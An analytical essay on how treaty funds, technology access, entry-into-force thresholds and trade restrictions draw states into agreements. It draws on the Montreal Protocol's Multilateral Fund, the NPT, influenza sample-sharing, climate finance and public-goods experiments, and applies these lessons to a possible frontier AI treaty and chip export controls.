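A transfer is money, technology or access that a state receives in return for joining a treaty or complying with it. It can bring in a state that would otherwise refuse, if it makes up for what that state loses by joining and the providers give up less than they gain from its membership.

### What a transfer has to cover

In the earlier example, inspections cost one group of states 4 a year and were worth 10 to the leading states, so any payment between 4 and 10 could work. The recipients might accept less than 4 if joining also brought them something directly, such as more foreign investment. They would not accept less in return for benefits that non-parties also enjoy, such as a lower risk of catastrophe if the leading states slow down.

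Payers have a similar temptation. If five leading states each gain 2 from the inspections, each would prefer that the other four pay. The states therefore need to agree on how much each will contribute to a fund, as well as on the total.

Treaty funds often pay a narrower amount called incremental cost. This is the extra cost of complying, compared with what the recipient would have spent without the treaty, minus any savings. Suppose a refrigerator factory has to stop using CFCs, which destroy ozone. New equipment and training cost $3 million, but the factory would have spent $500,000 on replacing old machines anyway. The substitute chemical costs $200,000 a year more, and the new machines save $50,000 a year in electricity. If the fund covers running costs for four years, the incremental cost is

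($3,000,000 − $500,000) + 4 × ($200,000 − $50,000) = $3.1 million

A grace period, which gives some states extra time before the limits apply to them, makes the same change cheaper. If the factory can wait ten years and its owner discounts future costs at 8% a year, spending $3.1 million then is equivalent to about $1.4 million now. The old machines will also have worn out by then, and substitutes may be cheaper.

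The calculation's weak point is that it depends on what would have happened without the treaty, which nobody can observe. A government that wants more money has a reason to exaggerate what it would otherwise have built.

### How India and China held out over CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 included a grace period that allowed developing countries to delay the limits by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year. But it contained only vague promises of financial help, and India and China stayed out.

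China and India used few CFCs at the time, but both were beginning to make refrigerators for their own people. If their roughly two billion people had each used 0.3 kilograms of CFCs a year, the total would have been about 600,000 tonnes, more than half of world use in 1986. The industrial countries could have stopped making CFCs themselves and still failed to protect the ozone layer.

The two governments wanted a fund to cover their extra costs and a guarantee that they could obtain the substitutes, which Western companies were developing and patenting. The United States opposed a new fund until June 1990, shortly before the parties met in London. The argument over technology there lasted several days and was sometimes heated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990).

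The sums were small enough for the parties to compromise on. A UN Environment Programme (UNEP) paper prepared for the negotiators put the cost of the first three years at $240 million to $260 million, while a US representative estimated $150 million to $200 million. The parties agreed on $160 million, plus up to $80 million if more countries joined. The extra money was mainly for China and India.

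### What the London agreement promised

UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) contains the full terms of the new Multilateral Fund. The fund would meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries, and donors had to pay for this in addition to their other aid. Eligible costs included converting factories, retiring equipment early, retraining workers and buying patents. The parties set contributions using the UN's budget scale, with a ceiling of 25% for any one country, so the United States owed $13.3 million a year. Some delegations had wanted each donor to pay according to its use of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1986.

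Developing countries got weaker commitments on technology. Parties had to take "every practicable step" to transfer substitutes on "fair and most favourable conditions", which left companies free to refuse a sale or demand a high price.

Another clause gave developing countries some protection if the help did not arrive. It stated that their capacity to comply would depend on the promised money and technology. A country that couldn't meet its limits because the help was inadequate could notify the other parties, who had to consider the matter at their next meeting. Until then, nobody could start non-compliance proceedings against it. This partly addresses the hold-up problem, because donors that stopped paying would weaken their own case for holding recipients to their limits.

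The Chinese and Indian delegates said they would recommend joining. In August the Indian government told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (1990), that membership would cost the government nothing, though manufacturers and users might face some expense. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer* also notes that neither country signed until the fund existed. The timing suggests money mattered a great deal. But the protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so their decisions do not show what the fund would have achieved alone.

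### The grace period and the double majority

The London meeting set a 2000 deadline for industrial countries to stop using CFCs, which was later moved up to 1996. Developing countries had to freeze their consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and end it by 2010. A factory owner in India therefore had about a decade while companies elsewhere tested the substitutes and paid for the early mistakes.

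A 14-member Executive Committee runs the fund, with seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. The committee and the full meeting of the parties try to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group.

This double majority makes little difference in the committee. Two thirds of 14 means ten votes, so at least three must come from each side anyway, and the double majority raises that to four. It matters much more in the full meeting, where 144 of the 198 parties are developing countries that can receive money from the fund. Without the double majority, if every party voted, recipients could reach two thirds by themselves and decide how much donors pay.

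The parties have governed the fund without using this rule. When a dispute over a seat on another committee threatened to force a vote in July 2026, an official told delegates that a vote would be the first failure of consensus in the protocol's 40-year history, according to UNEP.

### What the fund has spent and achieved

The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports $4.5 billion in grants for 10,584 projects in 144 countries. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, an expert body that advises the parties, calculated that 87% of the projects approved by late 2025 were complete (*Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund*, 2026).

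The definition of incremental cost ruled out some claims but did not settle the amounts, so governments had to bargain over them. India asked for $250 million to close its CFC production, and the World Bank estimated the cost at $179 million. After four years of argument, the fund granted $82 million, as Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000) reports.

Access to technology remained a grievance. Down To Earth's *A case of myopia?* reports that a foreign producer quoted an Indian company $25 million for the technology to make one substitute, although estimates put its actual cost at no more than $8 million. The article also criticizes the fund for not covering the high cost of patented technology, even though the London list had included patents. A promise to reimburse patent costs does little to help a country get the technology if the fund and the patent owner disagree about a fair price.

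Outside assessments of the fund have generally been favourable. Eight governments, including the United States and India, sat on the panel that guided ICF International's *Evaluation of the Financial Mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2012). The parties noted the results in UNEP's *Decision XXIV/11* and called the fund "an efficient and effective instrument" for helping developing countries comply. They were judging their own institution, but donors and recipients rarely agree on such praise. IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) estimates that the fund has also prevented greenhouse gas emissions, a side benefit of the ozone rules, at $0.07 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. IGSD is an advocacy group that wanted a larger fund, so its estimate deserves some caution.

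Payment did not guarantee compliance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which all countries had agreed to stop producing by 2010, were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the fund had granted $150 million to close CFC production. Emissions fell after the findings became public and China increased enforcement.

Donors may also be losing interest. On 7 November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029. Only $360 million of this is new, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and the rest is left over from earlier years. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that the expert panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. The new contributions are smaller than in any three-year period since 1994, even before adjusting for inflation. A large unspent balance softens the effect, but it will run out if countries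 spend it as planned.

In *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Pfluger (2010) credits much of the treaty's success to its fund and technology rules but warns against copying the treaty elsewhere. The CFC industry was small and substitutes were being developed, so the fund's costs were limited and would eventually end. The costs of a frontier AI fund would be neither limited nor temporary.

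### Nuclear technology in return for restraint

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers access to technology instead of compensation. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and obliges parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

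The IAEA provides some of this help through its technical cooperation programme, which covers radiotherapy for cancer, crop breeding, pest control and planning for nuclear power. Member states fund most of the programme through voluntary contributions, with a target of roughly €90 million a year in the early 2020s.

The programme is a weak incentive to join the NPT, because it began before the treaty and serves IAEA members that have never joined, including India, Pakistan and Israel. States suspected of cheating have also sometimes kept receiving help. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that Iran, Syria, Cuba and Sudan together received more than $55 million between 1997 and 2007.

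Some civilian nuclear assistance has spread the ability to make weapons. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls, which many developing countries saw as a breach of the promise of peaceful nuclear cooperation in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

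Researchers disagree about how typical India's case was. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Matthew Kroenig argued that the danger comes from sensitive help, such as plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, rather than from ordinary reactors. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) found a similar pattern in the IAEA's own programme, where help related to the nuclear fuel cycle was associated with a greater likelihood of weapons activity.

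These results do not prove that the help caused the weapons programmes. A government that is already considering a bomb has a reason to ask for fuel-cycle technology, and statistical controls can only partly correct for this. Nicholas Miller (2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek weapons. He suggested that a civilian programme makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

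If the same is true of AI, supervised access to a model might encourage restraint, because the recipient would depend on the service and the supplier could see part of what the recipient did. Giving a state chips that it can connect into a training cluster seems more like the sensitive nuclear assistance Kroenig describes.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty seems to have reduced proliferation. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons, even after they tried to account for the possibility that states with less interest in these weapons were more willing to join. But they did not separate the effect of access to peaceful nuclear technology from that of inspections, alliances or pressure from the great powers. Promising access has also not ended disputes over how benefits are shared. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without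 agreement on a final document, though the immediate causes were disputes over the Middle East and Ukraine.

### Contracts for influenza viruses

In the case of influenza, states without the technology controlled virus samples that foreign companies needed. Laboratories around the world send these samples to a WHO network that helps manufacturers prepare vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia withheld samples of H5N1 bird flu after learning that a foreign company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesians probably could not have bought enough of that vaccine in a pandemic.

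WHO's members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It is not a treaty, and its force comes from two obligations on companies:

- A manufacturer that receives virus material from the network must first sign a contract with WHO. It chooses from a list of benefits, which includes donating vaccines, reserving doses at affordable prices and licensing its technology to producers in developing countries.
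- Manufacturers that use the network together pay an annual contribution equal to half its running costs, which WHO initially set at $28 million. Most of this money helps countries prepare for a pandemic.

The contract binds the company directly, so WHO does not have to wait for legislation. But negotiating with each company separately halved what many of them promised. The framework also covers physical samples better than genetic data, so a company that works from a published sequence may never have to sign.

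### Climate finance and the $100 billion dispute

Rich countries promised at Copenhagen in 2009 to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, but negotiators had not settled what counted towards that total or how much each country owed. The Multilateral Fund, by contrast, had a list of eligible costs, a scale of contributions and a committee with power over spending.

The word "mobilise" allowed donors to count loans and private investment as well as grants. If a donor lends $100 million on terms that save the borrower $20 million, the loan counts as $100 million under one method and $20 million under another. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development calculated that rich countries passed the target in 2022 with $115.9 billion. Oxfam, which counted only the part of each loan that amounted to a gift and discounted projects with little connection to the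 climate, put the true value at no more than $35 billion.

The UN's climate secretariat, the UNFCCC (2025), reports that governments still disagree about whether they met the goal by 2022. It adds that the delay and the lack of an agreed definition and accounting method damaged some governments' trust in the negotiations.

In 2024, governments set a larger but still ambiguous goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with rich countries taking the lead, and $1.3 trillion from all sources. At the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, they could not even agree to put a proposal to triple adaptation finance on the agenda, according to Asianet Newsable's *Canada, UK Outline Climate Funding Plans as COP31 Talks Expose Divide* (2026). Developing countries will need an estimated $305 billion a year for adaptation by 2035, but received around $30 billion in public money from abroad in 2024.

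Delivery has also been unreliable. *Multilateral climate funds* (Eckstein, 2026) notes that Germany missed its own €6 billion target for 2025. The Adaptation Fund, which finances projects such as flood defences, sought $300 million in 2025 and received pledges of about $135 million, according to IIED's *Putting pledges into practice*. Both sums depended on what governments chose to give each year.

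A climate treaty also has a harder task than the ozone treaty, because replacing fossil fuels costs far more than replacing CFCs. Better definitions would have let recipients know how much money they had actually received, but would not alone have produced it.

### What restraint would cost a state without a frontier developer

No government has calculated the incremental cost of a frontier AI treaty, so the figures that follow are illustrations.

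For a state with no frontier developer, the easiest cost to measure is administration. The state would have to register large data centres, license some training runs and admit inspectors. An agency with 50 specialists at $150,000 each, plus $5 million a year for equipment and travel, would cost $12.5 million a year. Funding 100 such agencies, one per state, would cost $1.25 billion a year. The leading AI states could easily afford this, and the ozone fund's method would work reasonably well for it.

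Lost opportunities are harder to value. A government that gives up a $1 billion training run keeps the $1 billion, so it loses only what the model would have been worth beyond that sum. If the model would have brought $1.3 billion in benefits, the incremental cost is $300 million, but nobody can verify the $1.3 billion. Even if India had good reason to claim that it would have built frontier models, a payer could reasonably doubt that they would have succeeded.

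How much states would lose by joining depends heavily on the threshold. Most would lose almost nothing at first under a ceiling at the frontier, but they could lose ordinary national projects under the approval rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

Payment could also encourage the activity it is meant to stop. A government might announce a frontier programme, or start a cheap one, so that others would pay to close it. The ozone fund reduced this risk by refusing to pay to convert factories built after July 1995. An AI fund could also set a cut-off date, but this would favour countries that had started early, which is what latecomers object to.

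A ten-year grace period would be dangerous if it applied to the limits themselves. Ozone depletion depended on the total amount of chemicals released, so the Montreal Protocol could allow poor countries some extra use for a few years, but even one dangerous AI model could do unacceptable harm. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, it will fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. A grace period for reporting and inspection duties would be safer, provided that the ceiling on the most powerful models applied to everyone from the start.

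### What restraint would cost the United States or China

For a state with a frontier developer, the cost of joining would far exceed any existing treaty fund. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, an October article in Fortune. Not all of that is for AI, but if a treaty made a tenth of it useless, the loss would be almost $60 billion, about 13 times what the Multilateral Fund has granted in its history.

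The actual loss might be smaller, because companies could use many of the same chips to run existing models for customers. It might also be much larger, because investors expect future profits from models that a treaty would forbid. And a government that believes its security depends on a lead in AI may refuse to give up that lead for any sum that others would pay.

Cash is therefore a plausible way to bring in states with small AI industries, but not the two leaders. A state in between, with a few companies somewhat behind the frontier, might accept both compensation for unused equipment and guaranteed access to stronger foreign models.

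### Who would pay for a UN fund

The closest existing proposal is a Global Fund for AI. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggested an initial $1 billion to $3 billion to give the least prepared countries basic skills, data, computing power and models over two to four years. In February 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres set the target at $3 billion and called it "less than 1 % of the annual revenue of a single tech company", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026).

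Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft would together spend $3 billion in less than two days at their planned rate for 2026. The sum would also be modest for recipients. The United Nations classes 92 of its members as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked developing or small island states. Dividing the money equally would give each about $33 million, enough to rent around 2,600 hosted H100-class chips for a year at the cost estimated earlier.

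The proposal does not ask recipients to accept any limit on AI in return for money from the fund. Negotiators could add such a condition, but they would also have to replace voluntary gifts with firmer commitments, because a country that opens its data centres to inspectors needs to know that the money will still arrive in later years.

States would disagree about which scale to use. If a fund needed $1 billion a year, the United States would pay about $220 million and China about $200 million under the UN scale. Under a scale based on each state's share of compute, using the 2025 estimates, they would pay $750 million and $150 million. The compute scale resembles the 1990 proposal to charge donors by their use of CFCs. The United States would presumably prefer the UN scale and China the compute scale, though neither has agreed to pay anything. China receives money from the ozone fund as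 a developing country and might prefer to give AI aid through WAICO, where it has more influence.

The UN proposal also suggests a voluntary contribution from technology companies of between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would require contributions on $6 trillion of transactions. The proposal's precedent is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but that charge is compulsory for passengers in the countries that apply it.

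Whoever pays, the treaty could avoid part of the dispute seen in climate finance by promising an amount of computing power that recipients can check. A promise of "ten thousand H100-equivalent chips, available 95% of the time" is harder to inflate than a sum of money that might include loans, discounts or advertising credits. The parties would need to revise the unit as hardware improved.

### Whether contracts could bind AI companies

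A treaty body could sign contracts with AI companies, as WHO does with vaccine makers. A company might promise to pay an annual fee, or to provide 1% of its computing capacity to developing countries at cost. If it had the equivalent of a million H100s, 1% would be the equivalent of 10,000. A contract could also prohibit the company from cutting off a country's access without notice.

An American company could sign a contract to provide compute or model access even if the United States never joined the treaty, which is a major advantage while Washington rejects global regulation. But the company would still have to obey American export controls, so the government could stop it from delivering. Any such promise would need an export licence, or a clause that replaced the service with money if the government refused the licence.

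The company also needs a reason to sign. Vaccine makers sign because the WHO network gives them viruses, but no treaty body controls anything that frontier developers need as much. A treaty body could offer a safety certificate that many countries accepted, so companies would not have to repeat the same tests for each regulator. A group of states could also reserve data-centre sites or public contracts for companies that signed. Small states would have to act together, since a company could easily do without any one of them.

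## Making it costly to stay outside

A government may refuse even a generous payment to join a frontier AI treaty if it expects to benefit without joining. If the leading developers slow down, the risk of a catastrophe falls for every country, including those that have promised nothing. Economists say a state is free-riding when it takes a shared benefit and leaves the burden to others. A treaty's sponsors can't exclude non-members from the lower risk, so they need some other way to make staying outside less attractive.

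### Why free-riding keeps treaties small

The economist Scott Barrett has studied how many states would keep to a treaty that no outside authority can enforce. In his model, a treaty is stable if no party would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

In a simple version with ten identical states, each state that restrains itself loses 10 and gives every state, inside or outside the treaty, a benefit of 3. If k states join and restrain themselves, each party gains 3k − 10 and each outsider gains 3k.

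| States that restrain themselves | Gain for each party | Gain for each outsider | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 60 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 80 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 | 180 |
| 10 | 20 | none outside | 200 |

A state acting alone would give up 10 to gain 3, so it does nothing. Four states are the fewest that can gain by acting together. If one of the four left, the other three would each lose 1 by continuing, so they would stop too. The state that left would then get 0 instead of 2, which gives each of the four a reason to stay.

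A fifth party would do better by leaving, because the other four would carry on without it and it would gain 12 instead of 5. The treaty therefore has only four members and produces 80 of a possible 200. The six states outside it receive 72 of the 80.

Barrett's own version also lets states choose how much to restrain themselves. A paper published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization applies it to ten countries that share a pollution problem. Only three cooperate, and they achieve about 12% of the possible gain. The parties do more when another country joins and less when one leaves, which rewards joining. But when many countries are involved, one departure makes too little difference for the others to respond strongly. Barrett reached a similarly pessimistic result in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) with a second model, in which states deal with each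 other indefinitely and can renegotiate.

A treaty can suffer from free-riding even if every state joins. Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that states may all join a treaty because it demands too little of them. He also finds that cooperation is often hardest when it would achieve the most, because the temptation to free-ride is then large and only a severe penalty would deter it. States may be unwilling to impose such a penalty because it usually hurts them too.

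### Making each ratification decisive

An entry-into-force threshold can give a state a reason to ratify. Suppose ten states are negotiating a treaty. Without a threshold, one state could gain 27 by leaving the work to the other nine. If the treaty binds nobody until all ten ratify, that state gets 20 if it ratifies and 0 if it refuses, so it ratifies.

This works only if the state believes that the others would abandon the treaty. If nine states had ratified and one refused, the nine could drop the threshold and gain 17 each instead of nothing. A state that expects this will refuse and wait for its 27. In the example, the threat not to proceed is fully credible only with a threshold of four states, because if one refused, the remaining three would lose by going ahead. A threshold that states can freely rewrite therefore achieves no more than the original treaty did.

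*Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) shows that states will agree to a minimum number of parties and form a larger coalition if that minimum is binding. In practice, it can be binding because legislatures approved the treaty only on condition that rivals joined, or because changing the threshold may require every government to ratify again. Governments may also refuse to go ahead because they resent the free-riders, even if refusing leaves them worse off. Two laboratory experiments suggest that this resentment is a strong motive.

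### Experiments on joining and refusing

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2006), an early version of a 2009 article, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl put 88 people at the University of Amsterdam into groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, every player received 20 points and could contribute them to a common account. Every point contributed earned each of the four players 0.4 points in some groups and 0.65 in others.

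Before contributing, players said whether they would join an organisation that required its members to contribute all their points. Those willing to join then had to agree unanimously to set it up. Players who stayed out could keep their points and still share in the returns. The theory's main prediction was that three players would join at the lower rate and two at the higher rate, while the rest would free-ride.

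At the lower rate, 79 of the 95 organisations that groups set up included all four players. Groups went ahead 69% of the time when all four players were willing, but only 23% of the time when three were. Those three would have earned about 23 points each, instead of the 20 they could keep if nobody contributed. But the outsider would have earned 44, and at least one of the three usually refused.

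*The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) tested minimum membership thresholds with 72 people, who played in groups of six for 20 rounds. In each round, the players first voted on how many members a coalition would need and then decided one by one whether to join. If a coalition met the minimum, each member paid 10 tokens. In half of the groups, each payment returned 4.5 tokens to every player. In the other half, the returns varied slightly between players.

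For some groups, every payment brought a return, so the best result required all six players. These groups chose a minimum of six members in 72% of rounds, and the coalition then formed 95% of the time. On average, they earned 87.5% of the maximum. McEvoy and colleagues compare this with earlier experiments that had similar incentives but no minimum, where groups achieved between 22% and 60.5%. The lowest figure comes from *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, which found that few players joined a coalition that required members to do what was best for the whole coalition.

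For the remaining groups, payments beyond the third brought no return, so three members were enough. These groups chose a minimum of three in 59 of 120 rounds, but the coalition formed in only 28 of those rounds. In 18 of the 31 failures, someone who had voted for a minimum of three then refused to join. That player typically gave up a gain of 3.5 tokens rather than let three others earn 10 tokens more. In 22 rounds, all six players joined a coalition that needed only three. This wasted half of their payments but left no free riders.

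These results make the threat to abandon a treaty below its membership threshold more credible than the ten-state calculation implies, because people do reject profitable deals that let others free-ride. But a treaty that could work with a few members may also fail because those members resent the outsiders. Twelve groups of students playing for small sums are weak evidence about governments, though. Ministers, who have to justify a refusal at home, may be less willing to reject a large gain out of resentment than students were to reject 3.5 tokens.

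### The Paris Agreement and the nuclear test ban

The Paris Agreement on climate change could take effect only after at least 55 parties, together producing at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, had joined. The emissions requirement kept a large group of small states from bringing it into force alone. No single country had a veto, because even China produced only about a fifth of the emissions counted. China and the United States joined together in September 2016, and the agreement took effect on 4 November, less than 11 months after its adoption.

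The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until it is ratified by 44 named states, which had nuclear reactors and took part in the final negotiations. More than 170 states have ratified it, but nine of the 44 are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.

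The list of states that must ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty before it takes effect was meant to include every state able to build a bomb. India objected to being named and blocked the text at the disarmament conference in Geneva, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly. They have kept to the ratification requirement for 30 years, which suggests that states can carry out a threat not to proceed unless others join. But the threat gives a state no reason to ratify if it prefers no treaty. Only North Korea has tested nuclear weapons this century, so the ban has probably had some influence even though it is not in force.

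Modest demands may explain the Paris Agreement's quick entry into force better than its threshold does, since each government sets its own emissions target. A threshold also affects only whether and when a treaty takes effect, so the agreement remained in force when the United States left it.

The Kyoto Protocol shows how a threshold based on shares can accidentally give one country a veto. To take effect, the protocol had to be ratified by industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States rejected it in 2001, the others could not reach 55% without Russia. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Russia ratified the protocol that November.

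### Restricting trade with outsiders

A treaty can also reduce what outsiders gain. Suppose every party restricts trade with outsiders, and each party's restriction reduces an outsider's gain by 2. When four states are parties, an outsider's gain falls from 12 to 4. A fifth state would then do better by joining, because it would gain 5 instead of 4. A sixth would gain 8 by joining and 5 by staying out, and the incentive to join keeps growing until all ten states have joined.

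If each restriction costs an outsider only 1, a state doesn't gain by joining until eight others have. The treaty therefore stays small unless it reaches this tipping point, after which it attracts every other state. Negotiators can get it there by setting a threshold, so that neither the limits nor the trade restrictions apply until eight states have ratified.

The restrictions also hurt the treaty's members. If each member lost 1 for every outsider it stopped trading with, a four-state treaty would leave its members 4 worse off than no treaty, and at least six states would have to join before they gained anything. Outsiders may retaliate too. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" with tariffs on imports from non-members, but he assumed that all countries had agreed in advance not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying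 Global Public Goods*, do not find that promise credible. In their model with retaliation, linking trade to a common good either fails completely or succeeds only if enough countries expect each other to cooperate.

In an experiment in Germany, groups of five students repeatedly chose whether to contribute to a common good, and voted on whether to make trade cooperation depend on those contributions. In some groups, a single vote was enough to create the link. In others, the link required enough votes to pass the tipping point, and everyone who voted for it then had to contribute.

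The difference was largest when the gains from trade were small and the tipping point was four of the five players. After the first vote, all 20 groups that needed one vote had created the link, but their members contributed only 58% of the time. Only 8 of the 20 groups that needed four votes had created it, but their members always contributed. By the last vote, 15 groups of each kind were using the link, and members contributed 72% of the time in the one-vote groups and 100% in the four-vote groups. A majority vote without the obligation to contribute worked no better than letting one player decide. This supports combining trade restrictions with a threshold, although requiring four votes delayed the link in some groups.

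### What the Montreal trade ban achieved

The Montreal Protocol combined a threshold with trade restrictions. From 1990, its parties had to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties, and later exports to them. They also agreed to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and to stop importing those from non-parties. The parties could exempt a non-party that they found to be complying with the limits. They never extended the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as some electronics, though they considered it.

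The threat was credible because the parties had their own reason to carry it out. Without a trade ban, factories could have moved to countries outside the protocol and sold their products back to its members. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists preventing such moves among the reasons the protocol succeeded. Barrett calls this problem leakage and points out that it normally makes cooperation harder, although here it also gave the parties a reason to punish outsiders. When Russia later threatened to break the protocol's limits, the implicit threat of trade restrictions helped bring it back into line.

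The main statistical evidence is a 2015 study by Ulrich Wagner. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, it showed that ratification by some countries led others to ratify, and that the trade restrictions were the reason. This is what the tipping model predicts. But India and China joined only after donors had agreed to a fund, even though the trade ban was already in the treaty. Both had large home markets, so losing foreign trade in CFC products may have mattered less to them than to small exporters. The ban probably sped up ratification in general, but it was not enough on its own to bring in India and China.

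Barrett also thinks the fund made the threat of penalties fairer, because it paid developing countries' compliance costs. Without such payments, he argues, penalties could unfairly force a country to protect something it has no interest in protecting. He suspects the restrictions broke trade rules on non-discrimination, though no country had challenged them when he wrote. He doubts the method would work for climate change, because producing almost anything releases greenhouse gases, so governments would have to estimate the emissions behind every imported product.

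Frontier AI is closer to CFCs in this respect. Governments can identify an advanced AI chip at the border, and Belfield cites an estimate that only about one in 400,000 chips is of this kind. But a treaty could not realistically restrict every product made with the help of an AI model.

### Which states the treaty needs

Every state in the ten-state example has something to restrain, but most countries have no developer near the AI frontier. It would do little harm at first if those countries stayed out of the treaty, but the United States and China are essential. More states will become essential if training a dangerous model keeps getting cheaper.

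Negotiators could have the treaty take effect once countries holding a set share of world compute have joined. The 2025 estimate gave the United States about 75% and China 15%. A 55% threshold, which the Paris Agreement used for emissions, would therefore let the treaty start without China. Any threshold above 85% would require both countries, and they could meet a 90% threshold without anyone else. But companies own most of the hardware and the estimates are easy to dispute, so it would be simpler to name the two countries. A much longer list would give vetoes to states the treaty could do without, as happened with the nuclear test ban.

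A threat not to proceed would be believable, because neither power is likely to restrain its developers while the other races ahead. It would reassure each government that it would not be bound alone. But it would not pressure a government that preferred having no treaty, as the United States seems to at present. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said in September that the United States could neither trust China nor verify its promises, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). A social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after Washington had shown that its safety rules worked on its own companies.

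### How much leverage chips provide

The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the most important steps in making advanced AI chips. Each depends on the others for designs, machines, materials or manufacturing, so none could supply a state outside the treaty for long by itself. This makes a coalition of chip suppliers more stable than the coalition in the ten-state example, where any state can leave and the others carry on. But their dependence on each other also lets each supplier demand something for its cooperation.

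Belfield argues that states that supply AI chips would want to withhold them from any state that became a "compute haven", where developers could escape the rules. Such a state could undercut the suppliers' own companies and expose the suppliers to unsafe models. As in Barrett's account of leakage, the suppliers would protect themselves by carrying out their threat to withhold chips. Their chipmakers would still lose sales, however, and companies such as Nvidia have lobbied for access to foreign markets.

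The pressure to join depends on what a state can get without joining. Most countries can buy American AI chips without accepting any limit on AI development. A US rule of January 2025 would have capped sales to many of them, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. Making those sales conditional on joining would therefore mean threatening to take away something these countries have now. The threat could work on a Gulf state building large data centres, but it would also cause considerable resentment.

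China is in the opposite position, because the United States and its allies have restricted its access to advanced chips since 2022. If the restrictions would continue whether or not China joined, they give China no reason to join. In the ten-state example, a penalty of 8 that applied both inside and outside the treaty would not change the fifth state's choice. To give China a reason to join, Washington would have to offer to relax the restrictions once inspectors confirmed that China was complying.

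American supporters of cooperation do not always accept this. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September for a global slowdown that would include China, but also wanted the United States to keep its chip restrictions. The Associated Press reports that China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Amodei's position makes sense if the aim is to protect the American lead while talks continue, but it offers Beijing no reward for slowing down.

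Licensed chip sales have mixed effects on US leverage over China. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. Such sales keep Chinese developers somewhat dependent on American suppliers, which leaves Washington with access it can withdraw. But they also give China chips without requiring any safety commitment, so a treaty has less additional access to offer. The tighter rules of November 2026 restored some of what a treaty could offer.

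Repeated changes to the chip restrictions may do more damage than any single decision. Before a government accepts inspections in exchange for chips, it needs to believe that the next president will still supply them. A government that expects the restrictions to change again may stay outside the treaty and wait for a trade deal that lifts them without requiring inspections.

### Open-weight models and Chinese chips

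Countries outside the treaty could still use models with published weights. Chinese companies are promoting cheap open models around the world, and the Associated Press reports that American firms have begun to adopt them. A ban on American companies serving countries outside the treaty would therefore hurt those countries less than it once would have. They might have to use a somewhat weaker model, but it would be good enough for many public services.

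Open weights weaken chip controls only partly, because a country still needs chips to run a model for millions of people and many more to train a successor. A small state could run one model for its ministries on older hardware, but it could not develop frontier models that way. Chip restrictions would therefore still limit frontier development, the main concern of a frontier treaty, even if outsiders had access to useful AI.

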